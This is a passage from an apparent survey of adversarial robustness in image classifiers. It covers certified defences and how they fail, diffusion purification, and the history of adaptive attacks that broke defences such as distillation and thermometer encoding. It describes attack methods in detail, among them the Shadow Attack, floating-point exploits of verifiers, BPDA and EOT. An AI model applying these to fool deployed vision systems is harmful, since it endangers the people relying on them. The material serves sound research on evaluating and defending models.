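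Variation regularisation, a training method based on the theory, adds the variation over S to the loss. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained network against a mixture of ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and colour attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%. For an ℓ2-trained network, accuracy under warping rose from 0.8% to 34.4%, so reducing the variation under small pixel changes helped against at least one very different attack.

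Adding the same penalty to perceptual training raised accuracy under the strong LPIPS attack from 9.8% to 30.8% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. These are among the best results for unseen attacks, but the attacks still succeed on most images. The 12.6% is barely above the accuracy of a program that always answers "cat".

### Learning from the attacker

Another branch of theory drops the assumption and gives the defender access to the attacker. In 2021, Omar Montasser and colleagues proved bounds for a learner that has no description of the possible perturbations but can call on the attacker during training. Dai and colleagues point out that their own setting differs because the learner sees only a weaker attacker. Montasser's bounds no longer apply if the real attacker does something that the one consulted in training could not.

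Sihui Dai and others proposed a practical counterpart, continual robust training, in 2025. The defender starts with a network trained on the attacks known so far and trains it further whenever a new one appears. A penalty on the class scores helps the network stay robust to the earlier attacks. According to Talluri's survey, the method retained robustness better in tests of more than 100 combinations of attacks, but offers no guarantee against types of attack the network hasn't been trained on.

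The first users of a new attack therefore still succeed, until someone notices and the defender retrains. This delay may be acceptable if attackers can do little damage in the meantime. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. A week of such failures would be a nuisance for people using an ad blocker but could be fatal in a vehicle's vision system.

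### Shifted data

Inputs can also change without an attacker, for example when a classifier trained on photos from clear days is given photos taken in fog. Robustness to such shifts is related to robustness against unseen attacks, but the two can differ widely, because only an attacker searches for the worst case. When Kang and colleagues tested their snow attack, random snow had little effect on their classifiers. Snow optimised by the attacker caused far more errors, even though its flakes were fainter.

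Kaufmann and colleagues compared their attacks with ImageNet-C, a set of images corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and the like. Networks that did well on ImageNet-C also tended to do well against random versions of the attacks. When the attacks were optimised, the pattern of results was more like the one for ℓp attacks. Combining two augmentation methods, which randomly vary the training images, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under the optimised attacks only from 1.0% to 1.8%. Augmentation works better alongside adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adding one such method, PixMix, to ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised average accuracy under unseen attacks from 37.3% to 45.1%, although PixMix alone reached only 15.0%.

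Even a modest change in an attack's appearance can stop robustness from carrying over. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) added semi-transparent geometric patterns to half of a ResNet-50's training images. The network became robust to patterns with a different structure, but not to patterns in new colours. People given the simpler task of choosing among ten classes correctly classified more than 93% of the patterned images, even at the strongest setting tested.

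A certificate computed for a foggy photograph is as valid as one for a clear photograph, because each proof concerns one particular input. But shifted data can change how often a certified network is correct and how often it can certify its predictions. A certified accuracy of 60% on clear photographs therefore doesn't show what share of foggy ones the network will classify correctly, or how many of those predictions it can certify.

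## How can a theorem be true and the defended system still fail?

A defended system can fail even when the attacker uses only the kinds of change that the theorem covers. The theorem may guarantee something other than what the user needs, or it may describe an idealised system that differs from the one in use. The most common mismatch is that users want correct answers, but a certificate only guarantees that the system's answer won't change under the attacks it covers.

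### Certified wrong answers

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model puts in a different class. It is often described as a distance within which there are no adversarial examples, but Cullen and colleagues object that this assumes the image is unaltered and the prediction is right. If an attacker has already pushed a picture of a cat into the class "dog", the certificate guarantees that the model will still answer "dog" after any change within the radius, even one that undoes part of the attack.

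One example is a classifier that ignores its input, predicting the same class for every image and giving that class 75% of the votes. Under randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5, the usual formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34. On CIFAR-10, 90% of these certified answers would be wrong. A benchmark would show this as a certified robust accuracy of only 10%, but someone using the classifier on a new image doesn't know the right label and sees only the predicted class and its radius.

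An attacked image can even have a larger certified radius than the original. In the earlier linear example, the point (1, 1) was in class A, 0.7 from the boundary. If an attacker moves it 1.9 straight across the boundary, it lands in class B with a valid certified radius of 1.2. But the change has to be large, at least the sum of the two radii, because certified regions with different classes can't overlap.

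Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that such large changes can still be hard to see. Their Shadow Attack sets no norm limit on the change δ. For a chosen wrong class, it looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{wrong}}(x+\delta) + \lambda_c\,C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\,D(\delta).$$

The first term is small when the model is confident of the wrong class. C penalises large average changes to any colour channel, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, and D penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The λs are weights. These penalties make δ a smooth pattern of lighter and darker patches, like soft shadows. Against a smoothed classifier, the attack averages the first term over 400 noisy copies so that nearly all the votes go to the wrong class, which makes the certified radius large.

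| Images | σ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

If a correctly classified CIFAR-10 image and its attacked version had the average radii for σ = 0.5, the attacker must have changed the image by at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12, more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget. On ImageNet, the attacked images had smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten wrong classes there. A small radius may therefore be a useful warning of tampering on some data, but a large radius doesn't rule it out.

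The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the larger networks gave correct, certified predictions for an average of 29% of natural CIFAR-10 images and wrong, certified predictions for 33% of the attacked images. The certificates for the attacked images are true, although Ghiasi and colleagues call them "spoofed". They mislead only a system that treats a certificate as evidence that the label is correct or the image is unaltered.

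### Purification with a diffusion model

A theorem can also support the idea behind a defence without covering the defence itself. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds Gaussian noise to each incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model in many small steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern. Because DiffPure is not trained on attacks, they also presented it as a defence against unseen ones.

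The paper's first theorem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images can only fall as both receive more noise.

This does not determine what happens to any single image. Suppose every cat picture is the number 0, every dog picture is the number 1, and the two are equally common. An attacker turns each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0. The attacked distribution is identical to the clean one, so the divergence is zero even before DiffPure adds noise, yet every image now looks like the wrong class. Such an attack is far larger than DiffPure is meant to handle, but the theorem sets no limit on the attack's size. The theorem also holds when DiffPure adds so much noise that nothing remains of any picture.

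A second theorem does concern individual images. With high probability, the purified image x̂ and the clean image x satisfy

$$\|\hat x - x\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C + \gamma\,C_s .$$

Here δ is the attacker's change and γ grows with the amount of noise. C grows roughly with the square root of the number of colour values, and C_s comes from an assumed limit on the denoising network's output. The last two terms are never negative, so the bound is smallest when there is no purification. For CIFAR-10, with the standard noise schedule and the amount of noise used in the main ℓ∞ test, the middle term alone is about 27 on the model's pixel scale of −1 to 1, which is about eight times the length of a full 8/255 attack. The theorem helps explain why too much noise does harm, but it can't show that purification removes an attack.

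The evidence for the defence was empirical. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. One of their experiments already suggested that the first theorem wasn't the main explanation. When they replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones from the same diffusion model, robust accuracy fell to 39.9%, even though the theorem applies equally to both versions because it is about adding noise.

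A white-box attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole purification process, which takes a lot of memory to compute directly. Nie and colleagues used a numerical method that saves memory but can be inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead took gradients through a shortened version of the denoising. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.8% with these gradients and 74.4% with those from Nie and colleagues' method. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% under another improved attack. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected several errors in earlier gradient code and measured 48.1%. The three results are close, so 46% to 48% seems a fair estimate of DiffPure's robust accuracy when the attacker gets one try.

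Many attackers get more than one attempt. If an attacked image has a 0.9 probability of being classified correctly after each random purification, it will be classified correctly ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that tests with a single purification understate the risk from repeated attempts. Kassis and colleagues note that a sender of spam or phishing messages can keep resubmitting, whereas a login system might block someone after about ten attempts. They tested several rules for when an attack counts as successful, and proposed a modified defence that purifies an image several times and takes a majority vote.

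| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | The attack succeeds if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purification fails | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | One purification fails | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification fails | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 20 purifications of the final image fails | 30.9% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Any of 10 purifications fails at any step of the attack | 17.2% |
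| Kassis and colleagues | The majority vote of 10 purifications is wrong | 39.5% |

The classifiers behind the purifier differ between some rows, and Kassis and colleagues tested only 256 images. Sampling error could move each of their figures by several points, but it can't explain a fall from 71% to 17%. They also tried smooth changes that exceed the norm limit but stay within a limit on perceived difference. These changes reduced accuracy to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

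Kassis and colleagues trace the failure to the theory's assumption that the denoiser follows the true distribution of images. The denoiser is a trained network, so an attacker can look for an input that makes it produce an image of the wrong class. The researchers support this with their own theorem that a gradient attack on the whole system in effect optimises the denoising process. The theorem describes what the attack acts on but doesn't show how often it succeeds, so their main evidence is the measured accuracies.

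The certified defence of Carlini and colleagues also uses a diffusion model, but its theorem holds however poorly the denoiser performs. However, the ℓ2 radii it certifies are usually too small to cover the standard ℓ∞ budgets. DiffPure attempted the harder task of defending against those budgets, but without a certificate.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, calculating 100 + 0.4 − 100 from left to right gives 0, because 100.4 rounds to 100. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.4. If this sum is the score of the correct class and another class scores 0.2, the order of calculation determines the prediction. Networks usually run with about seven significant digits, so each error is far smaller, but errors can add up over the millions of operations that a single prediction may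 take.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such errors into an attack. They used adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, together with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. The attack works as follows:

1. Take an image that the verifier certifies, and darken it until the proof is about to fail. The verifier should certify the image at one brightness but not at a brightness lower by one part in ten million.
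2. Use the verifier to find the worst allowed change to this darkened image. The correct class still leads, but only by a minute amount.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of the result, and keep those that reduce the lead, until the network as it actually runs gives the wrong class.

The final image lies within the perturbation budget, where the verifier had ruled out adversarial examples. Jia and Rinard found such images for five implementations of the network's convolutions on CPUs and GPUs. Each implementation needs a separate search because each rounds differently.

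They also prove that suitable starting images exist for practically any network. If an attacker gradually changes an image that is robustly in one class into an image that the network puts in another, the first class's worst-case lead goes continuously from positive to negative, so it must pass through values as close to zero as the attacker likes.

This matters little for published certified accuracies, because few test images lie within one part in ten million of failing. It matters more if an attacker can choose the image being certified. The attacker may even supply the network, for example if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outsider's model. For this case, Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN gives a wrong result.

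Smoothing has a similar problem, because its theorem assumes noise with infinitely many digits. Suppose the three-digit computer adds noise with σ = 0.5. A black pixel (value 0) plus noise of 0.0123 gives 0.0123. If an attacker raises the pixel to 0.2, reaching the same sum would require noise of −0.1877, which the computer stores as −0.188, so the sum is 0.012. About 14% of sums from the black pixel have more than three decimal places, but none from the raised pixel do.

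A base classifier could check 49 black pixels after noise is added and predict class A if any of the sums has a fourth decimal place. On the original image, A would get more than 99.9% of the votes and a certified radius of about 1.6. Raising all 49 pixels by 0.2 is a change of 1.4, which is within that radius, but it would reduce A's share to zero. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a classifier, but an attacker who supplies the network could build one on purpose. Cullen and colleagues note that researchers in differential privacy, where smoothing originated, have had to deal with rounding for years, and they cite floating-point attacks that Jin and colleagues published in 2024.

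Jia and Rinard argue that tuning a verifier's settings can't solve the problem. A sound remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the true value. Some certifiers already did this for simple sums of products when Jia and Rinard wrote, but no one yet knew how well it worked for faster convolution algorithms. The proof must also match the arithmetic of the program that people will run. Quantised networks avoid the problem because they calculate with a limited set of whole numbers and need no such rounding.

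Mistakes in a certifier's code can invalidate its results too. Cullen and colleagues suggest following the example of OpenDP, an open-source privacy project whose developers check both the code and the proofs behind it.

### What a published radius gives an attacker

A valid certificate can also help someone search for adversarial examples outside its radius. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, designed an attack that does this. On the way to the decision boundary, the attacker takes steps longer than the current certified radius, because no adversarial example lies within it. Once the image is misclassified, the attacker uses the certified radius at that point to work out how far the image can move back towards the original and stay misclassified.

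For example, suppose the original input is at 0 on a line, the boundary is at 0.8, and each certified radius is half the true distance to the boundary. At 0 the radius is 0.4, so the attacker can skip everything up to 0.4. If a later step overshoots to 1.2, the radius there is 0.2, so the attacker can safely return to just above 1.0. The radius there is about 0.1, which allows a move to just above 0.9, and so on towards 0.8. Every point on the way back is a successful attack with a smaller perturbation than the one before.

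On smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5, the new attack's successful perturbations had a median ℓ2 length of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD. The new attack succeeded on 91% of images and PGD on 92%, and the new attack took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the medians were 1.14 and 2.05, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. The ImageNet medians aren't comparable because they cover only successful attacks, and the new attack may have failed on the harder images.

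The certificates remained valid. On CIFAR-10, the median attack perturbation was 56% larger than the certified radius, which also gives the defender an idea of how much a better proof could increase that radius. Cullen and colleagues advise model owners to keep the radii and the vote shares confidential, because anyone who knows σ can compute the radius from the votes.

This advice is sensible for a service that reveals only its answers, but it has limited value. A white-box attacker can run the certifier even if nobody publishes the results, and a black-box attacker may be able to train a substitute model. On CIFAR-10, knowing the radii gave attackers a modest advantage, making their perturbations about 10% smaller. The guarantee inside the radius still holds when attackers know the radius.

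### Is certification "security theater"?

Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, reassuring people more than they protect them. They worry that a company with a "guaranteed robust" model will see no need for other protections. They add that a certified radius means little without context, since an ℓ2 distance of 2 around an image might contain none of the other images in the dataset or all of them.

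Mangal and colleagues see certification as a way to end the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. They prove that certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy against any attacker who stays within the budget ε, provided that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and no allowed change alters an image's true class. A test set gives only an estimate of this bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 10,000 independent test images is at most about 1.2 percentage points too high, with 95% confidence. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the condition on true classes holds only roughly, because people no longer recognise some attacked images as the original class.

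Mangal and colleagues also prove a guarantee for each image a deployed system receives. Suppose the system computes a certificate for each image and answers only if the certified radius is at least ε. If an attacker changed the image by no more than ε, the original lies inside the certified region, so the model would have put it in the same class and the attack hasn't altered the answer. The Shadow Attack doesn't contradict this guarantee, because its changes were larger than the certified radii.

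Cullen and colleagues accept that a certified prediction stays the same if the attacker is known to stay within the radius. They object that real attackers may not stay within it, and that the original prediction may have been wrong. The two papers therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how people will use the results.

The check also lets an attacker force a refusal, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. In the linear example, suppose ε is 0.5 and the original point is 0.7 from the boundary. An attacker who moves it 0.5 closer leaves a radius of 0.2, so the system declines to answer even though its prediction is still right. To be sure of an answer under attack, the original point would need a radius of at least 2ε, or 1.0. The check must also be fast enough to run on every input in a running system, and Mangal and colleagues consider only Lipschitz certificates well suited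 to this.

Neither paper has much evidence about real deployments. Mangal and colleagues concede that few practitioners use certified defences. Cullen and colleagues support their warning about complacency mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which some companies have treated as advertising. The charge of security theatre is therefore a plausible but unproven prediction about users. The papers are right on the narrower point that nobody should present a certificate as evidence that an answer is correct or that an image is untouched.

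The main argument for certification also holds. A sound certificate rules out a drop in measured robustness like DiffPure's, which came from attacks that used better gradients within the same perturbation budget.

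## Why must a defence face attacks designed against it?

If a defence has no certificate, a better attack can always lower its measured robustness, as happened to DiffPure. The measured figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because true robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed change to each image, and a test tries only the few changes its attacks produce.

That bound can be very loose. Suppose a defence makes the gradient zero everywhere. PGD started at the original image returns it unchanged, so measured robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, perhaps 95%, while true robust accuracy could be 0%. PGD fails here because it relies on the gradient, and an attacker who knew the gradient was zero would search another way.

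Such an attacker carries out an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define this as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. They point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does.

### A record of broken defences

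Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and others proposed in 2015, trains a network on the class probabilities that another network produces. It reduced the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also withstood FGSM.

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks had failed. Distillation makes the class scores very large, so the attacks have no usable gradient. They scaled the scores down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the network to misclassify 96.4% of handwritten digits as a class they had chosen. A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three new attacks, which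 succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation.

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than people had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against an attacker who knew the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

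One of these defences gave the network an eleventh class, "adversarial", and trained it to assign attacked digits to that class. It caught 98.5% of attacks made on the original, undefended network, but this measured only how well it recognised one kind of attack. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded on every image, with changes that were on average only 10% larger than those needed against the undefended network (an ℓ2 length of 2.26 instead of 2.05).

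A similar defence used a separate network as the detector, so the attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner turned this into a single problem by adding an eleventh score to the ten class scores. It equals (D + 1) times the highest class score, where D is positive if the detector flags the image. If the highest class score is 10 and D is 0.2, the eleventh score is 12 and the image is labelled adversarial. If D is −0.2, the eleventh score is 8 and the image passes. An ordinary attack on these eleven scores, aimed at one of the ten real classes, fools both networks.

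Athalye and colleagues next examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven depended on gradients that misled attacks, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't push either defence's accuracy below what its paper claimed. One of them was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

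By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail, but they report every defence they chose. The inventors of twelve of them confirmed the results.

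Most of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack. Often this was an attack that had broken an earlier defence, reused without considering how the new defence differed. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

The table shows some of the drops on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The first two rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the rest from Tramèr and colleagues.

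| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

In the first and third rows, the combination did worse than adversarial training alone. If the defence severely weakens the attack used in training, the network learns from weak examples and remains vulnerable to stronger attacks.

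### How a defence misleads a gradient attack

Gradient masking can arise by accident during training, as in the unstable TRADES runs. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence makes it unavoidable, and they distinguish three forms.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because part of the defence isn't differentiable or is numerically unstable. The earlier linear classifier scores an input as 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5 and predicts class A if the score is positive. Suppose a defender rounds each input value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying. The input (0.7, 0.6) has a score of 1.0, and an attacker may change each value by up to 0.2.

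Rounding turns the smooth slope into a staircase. A tiny change to either value leaves the score as it was, so the gradient is (0, 0), and PGD stays at (0.7, 0.6) however many steps it takes. The adapted attack is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It computes the score with the rounding in place, but computes the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. This gives a gradient of (3, 4), so both values should fall. With steps of 0.08:

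- **Step 1** leads to (0.62, 0.52), which rounds to (0.6, 0.5). The score is 0.3 and the prediction is still A.
- **Step 2** leads to (0.54, 0.44), which rounds to (0.5, 0.4). The score is −0.4 and the prediction is B.

The attack has used 0.16 of its budget of 0.2. Rounding stopped PGD completely, but the distance to the nearest error rose only from 0.143 to just over 0.15, a gain in real robustness of less than 0.01.

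An attacker who sees only the scores could also have succeeded. The score is 1.3 at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.7 at (0.6, 0.6), a difference of 0.6 over a distance of 0.2, which gives the slope of 3. The flat parts of the staircase don't hide the slope if the attacker compares points that are far enough apart.

Thermometer encoding, a more elaborate kind of rounding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy under this attack was 0%, down from a reported 50%.

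The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to shatter gradients. In each layer it keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero, so even a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept and makes the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope of the loss over 20,000 random changes around the image at each step. A hundred such steps reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

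**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the image or the network each time they run. The gradient from one run may point in a direction that is useless for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), follows the average gradient over many runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x),$$

where r stands for the random choices and k is the number of runs. One of the nine defences from 2018 resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. Its inventors' strongest attack used a small fixed set of these patterns and left 32.8% accuracy. They had dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Averaging over randomly drawn patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

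**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a long chain of computation before classifying, such as an optimisation loop that cleans the image. The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit as it passes back through the chain. The attacker can avoid this problem by searching over a different variable, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. If the defence g cleans images, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searches over z without needing a gradient through g.

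Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each image with the closest picture that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own pictures and found adversarial examples there. A perfect version of the defence would return these unchanged, but the real one finds the closest picture only approximately, and its errors spoiled the attacks. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they did not break completely, and its remaining robustness came from its errors in finding the closest picture.

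### Attacks with the wrong goal

An attack can also have good gradients and still fail because its loss doesn't measure progress towards its goal. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and found that many defenders had tested with inconsistent losses.

Asymmetrical adversarial training has a separate detector for each class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its inventors tested it with an adaptive attack designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the "cat" detector gives a picture of a cat a score of 5 and the "dog" detector gives it 3. Changing the picture so that these scores rise to 9 and 7 increases the attack's loss from 3 to 7, but the prediction is still "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong detector's score relative to all the others, and tried each wrong class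 in turn. Accuracy dropped from 55% to 37%.

Another of the thirteen defences adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores then shift in an unusual way. PGD fails this test because it makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class. A minimum-distance attack also fails, because it stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the prediction. The defence's inventors had also tried an attack that averages over the noise, with little success.

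Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the attacked image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught at most 17% of attacks, compared with the 71% its inventors had reported. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

#### Dummy classes

The clearest recent case is a defence that Yanyun Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, which misleads AutoAttack. It gives every real class a dummy partner, so a ten-class network has twenty scores. Training steers ordinary pictures of cats towards "cat" and attacked ones towards "dummy cat". If "dummy cat" scores highest, the system still answers "cat".

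Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed in March 2026 why AutoAttack overestimates this defence. AutoAttack tries to make

$$z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i$$

negative, where z_y is the score of the true class. A change to a picture of a cat might produce scores of 2 for "cat", 6 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". The expression is then 2 − 6 = −4, so the attack has reached its goal, but the system still answers "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker has to make a different expression negative:

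$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i .$$

K is the number of real classes, and z_{y+K} is the score of the true class's dummy. In the example this is 6 − 1 = 5, which is still far from success.

Yu and colleagues' attack, DAWA, lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together, putting more weight on whichever is higher. The weight changes gradually. An abrupt switch would push down one score while the other recovered, and switching abruptly weakened the attack in their tests. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best-known version of the defence scored 58.6% under AutoAttack and 29.5% under DAWA. A chart in the same paper gives 56.8% and 26.4%, a similar gap of about 30 points. DAWA overtook AutoAttack's final result within three steps.

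RobustBench's three rules wouldn't exclude this network, because it has usable gradients, gives the same output each time and runs no optimisation while classifying. Its accuracy was 62.7% under PGD and four points lower under AutoAttack, which is quite an ordinary drop. AutoAttack had also fallen short before, when Croce and Hein ran it on four of the thirteen defences from 2020. On two of those, it only partly succeeded, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' attacks succeeded completely.

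### Hiding the gradient from people who can only query

Some defenders mask gradients deliberately and argue that this is enough against attackers who see only a model's outputs. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) alter the class probabilities that a service returns so that gradients estimated from them are misleading. On CIFAR-10, their defence reduced the success rate of the ℓ∞ Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7% when the attacker was limited to 1,000 queries per image.

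One of the defence's theorems concerns an attacker who tries small random steps and keeps those that seem to help. If the displayed gradient is at an angle θ to the true one, the attacker misjudges a very small step with a probability of about θ/180°. Javeri and colleagues measured many angles near 50°, which gives an error rate of 28%. The attacker judges the other 72% of steps correctly, so the search still makes progress, but more slowly. A second theorem guarantees a large slowdown if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, but the average angles they measured for ten images ranged from about 25° to 84°, all less than a right angle.

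More importantly, the defence never changes the predicted class. Every adversarial example for the undefended network therefore still works against the defended one, and true robust accuracy is unchanged. The defence has no effect on an attacker who uses only the predicted labels or transfers attacks from a substitute model. Javeri and colleagues claim protection only against attacks that use the scores. That has some value for a service that can cap queries, since the cap is a real limit on attackers. Athalye and colleagues rightly object to limits on computing power, which no defender can enforce.

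The adaptive tests are the weak part of the evidence. Javeri and colleagues modified the Square Attack in two ways, both based on techniques from earlier papers, and the modified versions succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of ImageNet images. The unmodified attack had succeeded on 33.8% on the same network under the ℓ∞ limit. Unless the modified versions faced a tighter limit, the changes did not make the attack stronger, so we still don't know how well the defence would resist an attack designed for it.

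### How to test a defence

The papers by Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues largely agree on what a sound evaluation involves:

1. State a claim that someone could refute, with the norm, the budget, the attacker's access and the accuracy. Release the code and the trained model.
2. Read the code as well as the paper, and work out which parts the defence depends on.
3. Attack the complete system, including any step that processes the image before classification.
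4. Choose a loss that rises only as the attack gets closer to success. If that is difficult, aim at each wrong class in turn.
5. Run the attack until more steps and more random starts stop helping.
6. Add attacks that don't use gradients.
7. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
8. After any change to the defence, design the attack again.

Step 3 alone is sometimes enough to break a defence. One of the thirteen defences compressed each image before classifying it. Its inventors claimed that it withstood changes to a limited number of pixels, but they had attacked the classifier alone and then checked whether compression removed the attack. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack against the compression step and the classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as on an undefended network.

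They also advise keeping the attack simple, because each extra part can fail and hide why the attack isn't working. For example, one detector rejected images that were either unstable under noise or unusually far from the decision boundary. Its inventors had attacked it with a loss made of four terms. Tramèr and colleagues first made an image that the network confidently misclassified, then used binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the attacked images.

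Athalye and colleagues list five signs that masked gradients are misleading an attack.

| Warning sign | Why it shouldn't happen |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than PGD | PGD can take many small steps and correct its direction |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| With an unlimited budget, attacks still fail on some images | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class |
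| Random guesses find adversarial examples that gradients miss | A gradient search has more information than a random one |
| A much larger budget hardly raises the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed |

Several published defences showed these signs in their own papers. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% under attacks transferred from another model. The defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture into the same grey one, so true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Its inventors had taken the same results as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell quickly at first as the budget grew.

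If adding steps to an attack never helps, the gradient is probably useless, but if it helps for a while and then stops, the search has probably converged, which is what a tester wants. Against asymmetrical adversarial training, doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues took this as one reason to think their attack was close to the best possible.

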